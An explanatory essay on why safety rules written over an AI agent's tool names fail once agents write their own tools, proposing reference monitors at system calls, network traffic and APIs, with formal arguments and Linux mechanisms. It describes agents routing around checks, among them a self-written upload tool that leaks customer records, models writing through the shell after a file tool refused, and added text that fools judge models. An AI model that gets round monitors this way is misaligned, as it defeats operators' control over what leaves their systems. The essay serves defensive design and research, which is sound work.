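# Enforcing AI safety rules at system calls, network traffic, actuators and APIs when agents build their own tools

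## Why rules written over an agent's tools go out of date

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act, for example by reading files, running programs or sending messages. It looks at the result of each action and chooses its next step. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system as a model inside a scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. A tool is an action that the scaffold offers. The model reads the tool's description and writes a call with a name and arguments, and the host program that runs the agent carries out the call and returns the result. The set of named actions that an agent can call at a given time is its tool vocabulary. This is the obvious place to write safety rules. An operator can allow one tool freely and require human approval for another.

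Suppose a company lets an agent work on a machine that holds customer records, on the condition that the contents of `customers.csv` must not leave the machine. The agent has a tool named `upload_file`, which sends a file to a web address. An engineer enforces the rule with a check that blocks any call to `upload_file` whose file argument is `customers.csv`. The check works until someone asks the agent to put a sales report online, and the agent writes its own tool, `publish`, which bundles every file the report draws on and sends the bundle off the machine. One of those files is `customers.csv`. Because the check runs only on calls to `upload_file`, it doesn't stop `publish` from sending the customer records.

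The company's rule is as sound as it was a week earlier, but the version written in terms of tool names is out of date. This happened without an attack, and it doesn't take a hostile agent.

A specification states what a system may and may not do, precisely enough that someone can compare an actual run of the system with it. The engineer's specification refers to a tool by name, while the company's rule concerns an effect. As long as the set of tools stays fixed, the engineer can make the two agree by going through the list and confirming that the check covers every tool that sends data. Each new tool makes that confirmation out of date, and no error message appears when this happens. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) defines a tool invocation by its effect, as any request from the model that makes a system outside the model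 read, write, compute or transmit information. By that definition, a run of `publish` counts as a tool invocation whatever the tool is called.

### Agents that build tools as they work

The customer file is an invented case, but agents that write their own tools are common. *Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides an unusually clear example. It describes an agent that repairs faults in real software projects and starts with only a bash shell, a text interface for giving commands to the operating system. The paper defines a custom tool as any script that the environment can execute. The agent uses its original shell both to write the script to a file and to run it. The opening prompt contains an instruction to write at least a simple editing tool, and a note that tools need not be general. The feedback message after each command includes a request to review the steps so far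 and decide whether another tool would help.

The agent, using Claude 4.5 Sonnet as its model, made an average of 3.28 tools per issue on a random subset of 50 issues. Some were easier-to-use versions of standard commands. One editing script, for example, prints a warning when the text it should replace is missing, while the usual command finishes without one. Others suited a single job. For a library-catalogue project, the agent wrote a script to read files in MARC, a format for publication records, and print them legibly. Xia and colleagues think the designers could not have supplied all these tools in advance. The need for a MARC reader becomes apparent only some way into the issue, and the agent often revises a tool after trying it. This is a problem for anyone who writes rules over tool names, because the list of names depends on the task and doesn't exist until the task is under way.

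Names are also a weak guide to what a tool does. Xia and colleagues matched strings in the script filenames to chart the tools by type, but the code varied from problem to problem even among the scripts counted as editors. Filenames are good enough for a chart, but a safety check needs more information about what the tool does.

Live-SWE-agent makes every tool call through bash, so the host program receives a custom script only as part of the command text. A check based on tool names must either block bash, which leaves the agent unable to do anything, or allow it, which also allows every script the agent writes. Other designs wrap each new tool for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for offering tools to models, so that the new tool's name at least appears in a list.

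Live-SWE-agent, now a year old, discards its tools when it finishes an issue, and its designers left keeping them across tasks to future work. Newer agents write much more. *CUAWright* (2026) describes a GPT-5.6 Sol agent with a local workspace, tested on the computer tasks of the OSWorld 2 benchmark. The agent saved at least one code file in 89 tasks (84.8%). It created 776 executable files and reused 192, meaning that those files appeared in at least two separate commands. Research on retention has also grown quickly. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 108 methods for coding agents that update themselves from experience, and 75 of them date from 2026. The collection is curated, so the count indicates where researchers are busy but doesn't measure how many deployed agents work this way.

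### What happens as tools accumulate

An agent that keeps its tools ends up running old code in new circumstances. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 683 papers in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, and their central point is that something legitimate in its original setting can become unsafe when the agent reuses it more widely or with more authority. For example, the `publish` tool is harmless if the report folder holds only charts. Its success there is evidence that it is useful, but not that the agent may run it on a folder of customer records.

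Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*. They argue that tool libraries grow and almost never shrink, and that a tool the agent wrote itself has no outside audit trail. An agent that keeps whatever works fastest will also tend to drop tools that verify permissions, because the checks slow them down. Lists of permitted tools therefore become less effective over time. In one of their examples, which is close to the running example, a tool named `upload_and_share_files` is made for harmless material but later handles sensitive files.

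The claim that libraries only grow is largely an argument from incentives, and is better read as a tendency that designers can resist. The survey by Zhou and colleagues lists several systems that retire what they have stored, some with a cap on the size of the active library. But even after someone deletes a defective skill (a stored procedure, sometimes with code attached), its defects can persist in newer skills that agents wrote by drawing on it, as Zhou and colleagues report from one of the works they cover.

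*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) has the best measurements. It used 25 test cases, each a pair of similar tasks. The first task was benign and gave the agent a reason to create a tool. In the second, security mattered and the same tool seemed to fit. A judge model rated the agent's conduct in the second task unsafe in 65.5% of cases on average across eight models, ranging from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. Lin and colleagues repeat a figure of "over 76%" from the study's introduction, but in the detailed results 76% is the highest rate for any model. Each case targeted a known type of vulnerability, so 65.5% is not an estimate of how often everyday tools go wrong. The models tested are also much less capable than today's.

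The split between causes is probably the more durable finding. Shao and colleagues separated cases where the tool had a flaw from cases where the tool was sound but the agent used it unsafely, usually by skipping a check. Averaged over the eight models, flawed tools account for 34.5 percentage points and unsafe use of sound tools for 31. In a separate hand-built case, an agent made a tool that strips a fixed list of personal details, such as name and phone number, from customer data. The agent then ran the unchanged tool on medical records. The tool left in age and postal code, which could be enough to identify a patient.

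Tools written for safety can have the same problem. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) concerns agents that write tools to detect risky actions. With DeepSeek and GPT-4o as the models, over 20% of the newly written safety tools contained vulnerabilities on average, again according to a judge model.

### Refuse the unknown tool, or let it through

A rule written over tool names has no entry for `publish`, so the operator must decide in advance whether the check will refuse tools that the rule doesn't mention or let them through.

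Refusing to let the agent write tools would have prevented the customer file from leaving, but it would also give up the benefit of those tools. In the 50-issue test, Xia and colleagues found that their agent solved 62% of issues without tool creation and 76% with it, a difference of seven issues. It is hard to tell how much of that gain comes from the tools. A version that could make tools but didn't get the reminder to reflect after each step made nearly as many (2.92 per issue) but solved only 64%, so some of the gain may come from the reminder. Still, an operator who sees even half of that improvement will be reluctant to forbid tool creation. According to *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026), an agent with narrow, unchanging permissions either eventually can't complete its work or asks for confirmation so often that people develop consent fatigue and stop reading what they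 approve.

Letting unknown tools through keeps the agent useful but stops enforcing the rule. The operator's written permissions stay the same, while every tool the agent writes expands what it can do under them. In the customer file example, this is how the file leaks.

As a compromise, an operator could have someone inspect each new tool before its first use, but the workload would be heavy. The agent in *CUAWright* wrote almost nine files for each task in which it wrote any, and about three quarters of them never met that study's test for reuse, so a human reviewer would spend most of their time on throwaway scripts. Approval would also have to apply only to the exact code reviewed and be canceled by any later edit. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) argues that a tool's name otherwise stays trusted after its code has changed.

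Automated review catches many risky tools but not all of them. In *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety*, a separate auditing agent cut the share of risky tools in the programming domain from 44.78% to 8.20% with DeepSeek as the model, which still left about one tool in twelve risky. Asking the agent to vet tools itself looks less promising. When Shao and colleagues gave agents outside software that contained hidden malicious code, the model that rejected it most often did so in 7.28% of cases. Explicitly instructing that model to assess safety first raised its rejection rate to 69.0%.

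Even a perfect code review would miss many of the unsafe cases in that study, because they involved a sound tool used in the wrong place. The danger can also change while the tools stay the same. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* gives the example of an agent that moves from editing and testing a program to deploying it, where a mistake has much greater consequences. Inspecting a tool when it is created can't show what it will do later with other files, so something has to monitor it while it runs.

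### An older form of the problem

Alignment researchers found a version of this problem in agents' goals before anyone found it in rules over tools. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) asked what happens to a goal defined in terms of an agent's model of the world, or ontology, when the agent replaces that model with a better one. For example, an agent that uses classical physics might have the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, defined as a condition on the movement of atoms. A quantum model may not include atoms as basic objects, and then the goal no longer has a clear meaning. De Blanc tentatively proposed mapping the states of the new model onto those of the old so that both predict similar observations after the same actions. His method assumes a fixed set of signals to the agent's motors and from its sensors, and he left the case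 of replaced motors or sensors to others.

### A checker outside the agent

A monitor is a program that observes what another program does and can block an operation before it takes effect. The engineer's check on `upload_file` is a weak monitor. James Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a 1972 report for the US Air Force, set out a stricter standard called the reference monitor. The system must invoke a reference monitor on every access that the rules cover, nobody under the monitor's control may be able to alter it, and it must be small enough to analyse and test thoroughly.

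Once `publish` exists, the check on `upload_file` no longer meets the requirement of constant invocation. Security engineers call this requirement complete mediation, meaning that every relevant effect passes the monitor before it happens. The check also may not be protected from tampering if it is part of the agent's own scaffold, since some agents rewrite their scaffolds. Lin and colleagues point out that a guardrail there is one more component that the agent's search for better performance can change or remove. A check that tried to keep up by working out what each newly written program will do could hardly stay small.

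Those failures come from placing the check at the agent's tools. A program on an ordinary computer opens files and sends data through system calls, which are requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel can carry out or reject each request. `upload_file` and `publish` have different names and may share no code, but on such a machine both must use system calls to open `customers.csv` and send data over a connection. This holds only under certain conditions, which need a proper argument. A monitored interface is a boundary of this sort, where a monitor can observe and block operations. A low-level operation is a single event at that boundary, such as opening a file or connecting to a host. Other candidates for monitored interfaces are network traffic, the programming interfaces of online services and a robot's motor commands.

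The proposal is to write safety rules about the low-level operations that every tool must use to affect anything, rather than about tool names. A reference monitor at the interface to those operations checks each one before it happens, regardless of which tool produced it or who wrote the tool.

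## The argument that every new tool must use the same basic operations

Let Σ be the set of low-level operations at the monitored interface. On the machine with the customer records, the important ones are opening, reading and writing files, connecting to a host and sending data to it, each with arguments such as a file name or an address. A trace is a finite sequence of these operations in the order they occurred, and Σ* is the set of all traces, including the empty one. Let Vₜ be the agent's tool vocabulary at time t. However Vₜ changes, every run of every tool in it produces a trace in Σ*. Lowering a run means reducing it to that trace.

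A rule is a set P of permitted traces. P must contain the empty trace, because otherwise the agent would break the rule before doing anything. P must also be prefix-closed, which means that cutting operations off the end of a trace in P always leaves a trace in P. The monitor stores the history h of operations it has allowed. When a tool attempts an operation σ, the monitor checks whether hσ, the history with σ added at the end, is in P. If it is, the monitor allows σ and the history becomes hσ. Otherwise, the monitor blocks σ and the history stays the same.

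The realised trace, meaning the sequence of operations that take effect, then stays in P. The proof is by induction on the number of attempts. Before the first attempt, the realised trace is empty, and the empty trace is in P. Suppose the realised trace h is in P after n attempts. If the monitor blocks the next attempt, the realised trace is still h. If the monitor allows it, the realised trace becomes hσ, which the monitor has confirmed is in P. Either way, the realised trace is in P after n + 1 attempts.

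Vₜ doesn't appear in the proof. The step from n to n + 1 is the same whether an operation comes from a tool that an engineer installed last year or from a script that the agent wrote a minute ago.

The proof doesn't use prefix closure either, but prefix closure stops the monitor from blocking permitted work. If a whole trace is in P and P is prefix-closed, every prefix of that trace is also in P, so the monitor lets each step through. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) defines soundness as the guarantee that everything that takes effect obeys the rule, and transparency as the guarantee that the monitor preserves executions that already obey it. A monitor that blocks every operation is sound, so soundness alone doesn't make a monitor useful.

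### Lowering `upload_file` and `publish`

For the customer file, the engineer might choose the rule that after any read of `customers.csv`, nothing on the machine may send data to an outside host. A run of the original tool on that file lowers to four operations:

```
open(customers.csv)  read(customers.csv)
connect(host)  send(host)
```

A run of `publish` is longer because of the bundling:

```
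open(sales.csv)  read(sales.csv)
open(customers.csv)  read(customers.csv)
open(bundle.zip)  write(bundle.zip)
connect(host)  send(host)
```

In both cases the history already contains `read(customers.csv)` when the tool attempts `send(host)`. Adding the send would give a trace outside P, so the monitor blocks it. The monitor can do this without any information about `publish`, including its name.

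A very similar rule, which forbids sending any message after reading any file, is the first worked example in Schneider (2000), *Enforceable Security Policies*, the paper that began the formal study of what monitors can enforce. Schneider represents the rule as an automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states as operations arrive. The first state means that no file has been read yet, and it allows every operation. Reading a file moves the automaton to a second state, which has no transition for a send, so the monitor stops the program if it attempts one. A monitor for the customer file can likewise store just one bit about the past, recording whether the file has been read.

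The monitor keeps one history for the whole machine, so if the agent reads the file with one script and sends data with another an hour later, the monitor still blocks the send. This also means that an agent that opens `customers.csv` only to count its rows can't send anything afterwards, even a chart unrelated to customers. More precise rules exist, but they take more work to write and check.

### Four premises

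The proof is easy, but it applies to a real machine only if four premises hold, and any one of them can fail on its own.

Every relevant effect must appear in Σ and reach the monitor before it happens. In the example, the relevant effect is data leaving the machine, and the rule covers only data that leaves through an operation the engineer has classed as a send. Schneider warns that a system may offer many ways to send messages, some of them "buried deep within the bowels of the target", and that the definition of a send has to include them all. If the engineer overlooks one, customer records can leave through it even though the realised trace stays in P, as the proof guarantees. Finding every route takes substantial work, and some effects don't cross a given interface at all. But the list of routes, unlike the list of the agent's tools, doesn't grow each time the agent writes a script.

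The operations in Σ must also keep the same meaning while the rule is in force. Σ can be infinite, since there is no limit to the number of possible file names, but the list of operation types and what each type does must stay fixed. An ordinary script adds nothing to that list, though a new hardware device or online service might. An operation's meaning can also change. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) discusses rules that limit an agent to certain domain names. A domain name's owner can assign it a new network address, so connecting to the same name can reach a different machine tomorrow. The paper's design translates names into addresses, keeps that translation fixed for a declared period, and treats any later change as a new translation that must meet the same conditions. Operating systems, online services and robots satisfy this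 premise to different degrees.

Next, the rule must be expressible over Σ, and it must be possible to decide from h and σ alone whether hσ is in P. An `open` operation includes a file's name but not whether the file contains customer data. If someone saved a backup under another name last year, reading it won't trigger a rule about `customers.csv`. Schneider calls operating system concepts a coarse basis for stating the least access that a program needs, and notes that they often force a rule to approximate what people want. The decision may also require memory. For instance, a rule about a running total needs a stored number that can grow without bound. Schneider didn't think this was a problem in practice, because the rules that real systems enforce seem to need only modest storage.

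Finally, the agent must not be able to change the monitor, P or the stored history. Schneider calls this isolation, and one way to achieve it is to keep the automaton's state and transitions where the monitored program can't write. This rules out a monitor inside the agent's scaffold, as well as a well-protected monitor that loads P from a settings file the agent may edit. The monitor can help guard its own files by treating writes to them as forbidden operations, but only if Σ includes every way of changing those files.

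### Rules that a blocking monitor can't enforce

Even when all four premises hold, a monitor can't enforce every rule an operator might want. Schneider considered monitors that watch a program's steps and halt it when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor observes one execution, so the rule has to be a condition on single executions. The monitor can't observe future steps, and the program might stop at any moment, so the monitor can't allow a forbidden beginning even if later steps could make up for it. It also has to reject a bad execution after finitely many steps. Rules that meet these conditions are safety properties, which means that every violation can be recognised at some finite point in the trace and nothing afterwards can undo it.

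"The agent never opens the payroll file" is a safety property, but "the agent eventually delivers the report" is not, because no finite trace violates it. An agent might still deliver the report however long it has been idle. Schneider makes the same point with a shop. After a customer pays, a monitor can stop the shop from doing anything except providing the service, but it can't make the shop provide it. Safety properties are easy to combine, because several monitors running together enforce all of their rules. An operator can therefore add a new rule without redoing the proof for the old ones.

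A monitor can enforce more rules if it can do more than halt the program. Ligatti and colleagues analysed monitors called edit automata, which can suppress an operation and insert it later. An edit automaton can report to the program that its operations have succeeded, hold them back until the whole sequence turns out to be valid, and then perform them, much as a database handles a transaction. It can therefore enforce some rules that aren't safety properties, such as a rule that a program which does anything must eventually perform an audit.

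The trick fails when the program needs a real answer from outside. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor can't pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, and then decide not to send it. This is a serious restriction for AI agents, which choose each step after seeing the last one's result. A monitor could hold an agent's file edits in a scratch copy of the disk, but it usually can't do the same for a request to an online service.

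Some safety properties are also unenforceable because the monitor can observe the event that breaks the rule but can't prevent it. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) includes this distinction between observing and preventing in its definition of enforceability and illustrates it with two rules about time. The first forbids logins for three time units after a failed login. The monitor can't prevent the failure or stop the clock, but it can enforce the rule by refusing the login. The second requires a delivery within three time units of every request. A monitor can't enforce this rule because the violation occurs when the deadline passes, which it can't prevent. In general, a rule is enforceable only if every violation occurs through an event that the monitor controls.

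Besides clocks, Basin and colleagues mention administrative actions such as assigning permissions. A monitor can stop the agent from writing customer records into a public folder, but it may be unable to stop an administrator from making a private folder public after the agent has written to it. Khoury and Hallé (2018), in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, add that preventing an event and causing it are separate powers. One of their examples is an email, which a monitor can block but can't send on the program's behalf.

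### Why "the contents must not leave" isn't a rule about one trace

The company's actual rule about the customer file has a more basic problem. Suppose the agent reads the file and then sends the word "yes" to an outside host. Whether this reveals anything about the customers depends on whether the agent would have sent something else if the records had been different, and we can't determine that by inspecting only the trace of what it did.

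*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the general theory. Its central example is noninterference, which requires that the commands of users with access to secrets have no effect on what users without access observe. Whether a system may produce a given trace then depends on which other traces it can produce. Noninterference is therefore a condition on sets of traces, or hyperproperty, while "no network write after a file read" is a condition on each trace separately.

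Blocking can even break a secrecy rule, although removing executions can never break a safety property. In one of their examples, a system outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, with nothing determining which. The possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. If blocking leaves only the executions that output the secret bit, the system leaks it every time.

In practice, as Schneider noted, a monitor meant to stop information leaks enforces a stricter rule about single traces. The ban on sending after reading `customers.csv` is one such rule. It prevents every later send that depends on the records, provided that Σ includes every way of reading and sending, but it also blocks many sends that would have revealed nothing.

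### The exact boundary for agents

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, works out which rules a gate can enforce if it checks an agent's actions one at a time. The gate can allow an action, block it or substitute another, but it must decide before the action takes effect, because effects are irreversible. For any rule that permits something, Ray proves that such a gate can be both sound and transparent if and only if the rule is a safety property and an automaton of a specified kind can recognise which finite traces are still permitted. The automaton has a finite set of states, a fixed number of slots for storing data, and counters that it can keep separately for each recipient or other key. It can also consult a fixed list of yes-or-no facts about each action, which Ray assumes are correct.

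When both conditions hold, the gate runs the automaton and blocks whatever the automaton rejects, like the monitor in the induction proof. For the converse, suppose that a gate enforces a rule that isn't a safety property. Then there is an endless forbidden trace such that every finite beginning of it could still continue into a permitted trace. If the agent proposes this trace one action at a time, the history including each proposed action is also the beginning of a permitted trace, so transparency requires the gate to allow that action. The gate therefore allows the entire forbidden trace, which contradicts soundness.

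Ray's gate can't reliably enforce a rule that every payment must have a later confirmation, for example. Blocking the payment interferes with an agent that was about to confirm, but if the gate allows it and no confirmation comes, the money has already gone. An edit automaton could hold the payment until the confirmation arrives, but Ray's gate can't delay actions. An engineer can often avoid the problem by requiring confirmation before each payment instead, which is a safety property.

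Ray's examples are tool calls such as `send_email`, and the theorem assumes a fixed, finite list of action types. An agent that writes new tools breaks that assumption if each tool counts as an action type. The assumption is much more plausible when the actions are low-level operations, and the same proof applies.

Checking one action against a rule is usually quick, but analysing the rule in advance can be much harder. Ray shows that if rules may use two counters that go down as well as up, with tests for zero, no program can always determine whether a rule will ever forbid anything. A program can always determine this for a restricted language whose counters only go up and are compared only with fixed limits. That language can still express spending caps per recipient, quotas and bans on sending after a user revokes access, so engineers have good reason to stay within it.

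Assuming that the yes-or-no facts are correct is a strong assumption. For example, deciding whether an email contains personal data requires interpreting its meaning, so in practice another model has to judge it. If that model misses a fraction β of violations and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of H forbidden attempts gets through is 1 − (1 − β)^H. With a 1% miss rate and 100 forbidden attempts, that chance is about 63%.

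Ray also ran experiments on judges. When a small agent model ran 949 episodes without a gate, attacks succeeded in 4.7% of them. A gate with a 3-billion-parameter judge reduced this to 0.4%, but it blocked 78% of calls, and the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. A gate with a 7-billion-parameter judge blocked only 12% of calls, but its effect on attacks was too small to distinguish from chance. Stronger judges would presumably do better. In a separate test, adding a short piece of text to what the judge read, without changing the action itself, raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. These results are a good reason to write rules, wherever possible, about things a monitor can read directly, such as a path or an address.

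### A soundness theorem and its assumptions

David and colleagues proved a version of the induction argument for agents that test websites for security flaws, and checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. These agents need to attack the client's systems and leave everyone else's alone. In the researchers' main example, the agent may contact only the client's subdomains and report only to the operator's dashboard. It may make at most 10,000 web requests, using only two types that retrieve information.

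They call such a set of limits an alignment contract. For each event, the monitor checks that the target is in scope, that the contract allows this type of operation and doesn't also forbid it, that the total cost so far stays within budget, and that any declared flow of data goes to an approved destination. Under the theorem, whatever finite sequence of events an agent proposes, the sequence of events that the monitor allows satisfies the contract. The theorem makes no assumption about the model, so it holds even if the model is following instructions hidden in a web page. For example, if a page on an allowed site redirects the agent to another company's domain, the monitor allows the original request and blocks the one that follows the redirect.

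David and colleagues also explain why inspecting new tools in advance can't replace the monitor. For any program M, someone could build a tool that simulates M and then attempts a forbidden operation if and only if M finishes. A checker that could always tell whether a tool will attempt something forbidden could therefore always tell whether a program finishes. This is the halting problem, which no program can solve. A cautious checker can still reject every tool that might misbehave, but it will also reject some harmless ones. The monitor avoids the problem because it responds when a tool attempts a forbidden operation and doesn't have to predict whether the tool will.

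All this depends on what David and colleagues call the Effect Observability Assumption, which corresponds roughly to the premise that every relevant effect appears in Σ and reaches the monitor in time. They divide it into three obligations. Each real effect within the contract's subject matter must produce a correct event. Each event must reach the monitor before the effect happens, and a refusal must prevent the effect. The description of each event must list every disclosure of data that the operator intends to control.

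Encryption shows how these obligations can determine where the monitor has to go. A monitor in the kernel can observe the address the agent connects to, but not whether an encrypted web request retrieves a page or submits a form. A contract about types of request therefore needs a monitor where the request is readable, such as in a proxy (an intermediary that handles web traffic) or a wrapper around the agent's tools. A script the agent writes can bypass the wrapper, so a proxy is the better choice here, with the script confined to a sandbox whose only route out is through the proxy. David and colleagues likewise require that tools acquired during a run stay in sandboxes that preserve complete mediation.

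The obligation to list disclosures is harder to meet. When `publish` sends `bundle.zip`, the contract's disclosure check works only if something has already labelled the bundle as containing customer data. The theorem's monitor checks the label and doesn't look inside the file. The theorem doesn't cover data hidden in permitted content, information carried by the timing of operations, or the agent's intentions.

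### What the theorems leave to the engineer

Lean confirms only that the conclusion follows from the definitions. A particular kernel hook could still miss some file accesses, and the code that turns raw operations into events could still mishandle some forms of a file path. David and colleagues leave it to others to implement the monitor and to measure how much useful work an agent can still do under a strict contract.

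The engineer also has to write P, and the monitor will enforce any mistakes in it. The website contract forbids all file operations, so an agent that needs to read saved pages from disk will fail until someone adds a rule allowing it. If the client's pages load code from another company's servers, the contract has to name those servers or the agent can't load the pages fully. Transparency doesn't prevent these failures, because it only protects the traces that P permits.

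What the agent does after a block makes no difference in the induction proof, since every later attempt goes through the same check, but it matters a great deal when the check relies on a fallible judge. In a rerun of 389 tasks with and without a gate, Ray found attacks that succeeded only when the gate was on. There were 5 with the 3-billion-parameter judge and 22 with the 7-billion-parameter one. Blocking an action had changed what the agent did next. Ray proves that records of an agent running without a gate, even combined with the judge's error rates, can't in general show how well the agent and gate will work together. An engineer therefore has to test the agent with the gate switched on, and count the legitimate operations it blocks as well as the violations it stops.

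## Operating system calls as the fixed interface

Several parts of the Linux kernel can check a system call, and each has access to different information. An engineer who wants to build a reference monitor at the system call interface has to choose among them based on what the rule refers to.

### One file write, from script to disk

Suppose `publish` is a Python script that creates `bundle.zip` and writes the collected files into it. According to Linux man-pages' *syscalls(2)* (2024), programs generally make system calls through wrapper functions in a shared library, usually the C library, rather than directly. The wrapper puts a number identifying the call into a processor register and the arguments into other registers, then runs an instruction that hands control to the kernel. Engineers call this handover a trap.

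On 64-bit x86 processors, Chromium's *Linux System Call Table* lists `open` as call number 2 and `write` as number 1. On the left below is what the script requests, and on the right is what arrives in the registers:

```
open("bundle.zip", create and write)    2  (0x7f3a10c4d2b0, 577, 438)
write(file 5, contents, 48210 bytes)    1  (5, 0x55e19b20c010, 48210)
```

The long values starting with 0x are pointers, the addresses in the script's memory where the kernel will find the file name and contents. A seccomp filter, the first check, runs at this point and can use only the right-hand column.

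If the filter allows the `open` call, the kernel copies the file name out of the script's memory, follows any links and works out which file or folder the name refers to. It applies the ordinary file permissions and then runs its security hooks, fixed points in the kernel's code where security modules can refuse an operation. Landlock and eBPF programs run their checks there. If every check passes, the kernel opens the file and returns a file descriptor, a small number (5 in this example) that the script then uses to refer to the file.

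The `write` call reaches the kernel the same way, but passes the descriptor instead of a name. The kernel copies the contents into its own memory and usually sends them to the disk a little later. If a check refuses either call, the kernel returns an error number. The wrapper stores that number where the program can find it and returns −1, according to the same Linux man-pages entry. Python then reports a permission error, which the agent reads in its tool's output.

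### What each mechanism can check

A seccomp filter is a small program that receives the call number, the raw arguments and a little other information, and returns a decision, such as allowing the call, refusing it with an error number or killing the process. Child processes inherit the filter. Because the filter can't follow pointers, it can detect that a script is trying to open some file for writing but can't distinguish `customers.csv` from `sales.csv`. *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, states that system call filtering "isn't a sandbox". It describes filtering as a way to reduce the kernel code that a program can reach, which sandbox builders are expected to combine with other mechanisms.

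Landlock can use file names. A process uses it to restrict itself, listing the kinds of access to control and then the folders and network ports where it should still have them (Salaün, *Landlock*, 2026). This requires no special privileges. The restrictions pass to every process it starts afterwards, and a restricted process can add restrictions but never remove any. A program can therefore restrict itself before launching an agent, and every script the agent writes will run under the same rules.

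The simplest Landlock policy for protecting the customer records leaves their folder off the list of readable ones. Landlock is less helpful if the agent needs the records for its work. Its network rules specify ports rather than hosts, so it can't allow connections to the company's own server while blocking connections to the same port on other servers. It also doesn't track which files a process has read, so it can't stop a process from sending data only after it has read `customers.csv`. Landlock currently can't restrict a few operations at all, including changes to a file's permissions.

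The most flexible option is eBPF, a system for running small programs inside the kernel. The kernel checks each program before loading it and rejects any that it can't show to be well behaved, for example in how the program uses memory. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *LSM BPF Programs*, privileged users can attach these programs to the security hooks to impose a policy on the whole machine. eBPF Docs' *Program type BPF_PROG_TYPE_LSM* gives the example of a hook that runs when a process creates a network socket. The attached program returns 0 to allow the socket or an error value to block it. If an engineer instead attaches the program to a particular group of processes, 0 blocks and 1 allows, so a program copied from one setting to the other without changing its return values will allow what it was meant to block.

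eBPF programs can also store data between events, so two of them can run the one-bit monitor for the customer file. One sets the bit when any process opens the file, and the other blocks sends to outside hosts from then on. Attaching or removing these programs requires administrator rights, so an agent that runs as an ordinary user can't switch them off.

### Blocking first, or killing the process afterwards

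Seccomp's kill action ends the process without carrying out the call, so it prevents the effect just as a refusal does. Many monitoring tools do not block calls this way. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes an eBPF tracer that follows an agent's work across processes and files. The tracer updates its records only after an operation succeeds, because failed attempts would otherwise create false links between processes and files. In a test, it reconstructed a chain of events that passed through a file to another process and was missing from the application's own log. Tracing slowed the whole workload by 0.2 to 3.5%.

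Such a record is valuable to an investigator, but it comes too late to stop the operation it describes. A program that reads the records and kills any process that breaks the rule might prevent the second half of a large upload, but it can't bring back the customer data already sent. The loss may be smaller when a process overwrites a local file, because someone can restore the old version from a backup.

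Killing a process can also fail. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three coding agents and found that Claude Code's command for stopping a background task reported success and deleted the task from its list while the process kept running.

A check made before a system call runs can still fail if the data it checked changes before the kernel uses it. Seccomp can pause a call and pass it to a supervisor, an ordinary program outside the kernel that can read the file name from the script's memory. If the supervisor approves the name and tells the kernel to proceed, the kernel reads the name again, and another part of the script may have changed it by then. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. The supervisor can avoid it by copying the name once, opening the file itself and handing the open file to the script.

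Seccomp filters avoid race conditions by never following pointers, so they also can't read file names. Security hooks are a better solution because they check the file that the kernel has already found. Salaün cites race conditions and the difficulty of reproducing the kernel's logic exactly as reasons not to rely on sandbox managers outside the kernel.

Landlock checks permission when a process opens a file but doesn't check again at each read or write, and its restrictions don't apply to files that were already open. The launcher therefore has to apply the restrictions before it gives the agent access to any files. Rules that depend on what the agent did earlier need more frequent checks. For example, a ban on sending data after reading the customer file has to be checked at every send, because the agent may have opened the connection before it read the file.

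### What coding agents enforce today

Li and colleagues took 116 mechanisms from standard operating systems textbooks and looked for the counterpart of each in deployed agents. They judged 65 to be missing and another 26 to be present, but with protection that depends on the model's compliance or on a check that can be bypassed by another route. Most of these judgments are based on documentation, source code and argument. They tested 25 of the mechanisms in thirteen experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, the command-line coding agents of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

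Each run started in a fresh container (an isolated environment) without internet access. In some runs, a fixed script issued the tool calls instead of a model, which showed what the host program would block regardless of what a model decided. In the others, a real model chose the actions, and all three products used the same model. The researchers repeated each real-model test five times.

According to their documentation and source code, all three products offer some form of sandbox around the agent, but they rely on it to different degrees. In its default and file-editing modes, Codex CLI uses a kernel sandbox to control writes outside the agent's workspace, whereas Claude Code asks the user for approval. All three also have a mode that bypasses the usual permission checks.

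| Test | Claude Code | Codex CLI | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| File tool writes outside the workspace, bypass mode | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |
| Shell command writes to the same place, bypass mode | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Built-in web-fetching tool checks for internal hosts | Yes | No such tool | Yes |
| Shell command reaches an internal host | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Runs in which a real model reached that host | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

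As expected, a shell command can write anywhere in a mode meant to skip checks. Gemini CLI's file tool still blocked writes in that mode, but this protected nothing. In all five runs with a real model, the model wrote the file through the shell, and in four of them it did so after the file tool had blocked the write. An agent that gets an error from one tool tries the next. The check on `upload_file` failed in the same way, except that in that case both tools came with the product.

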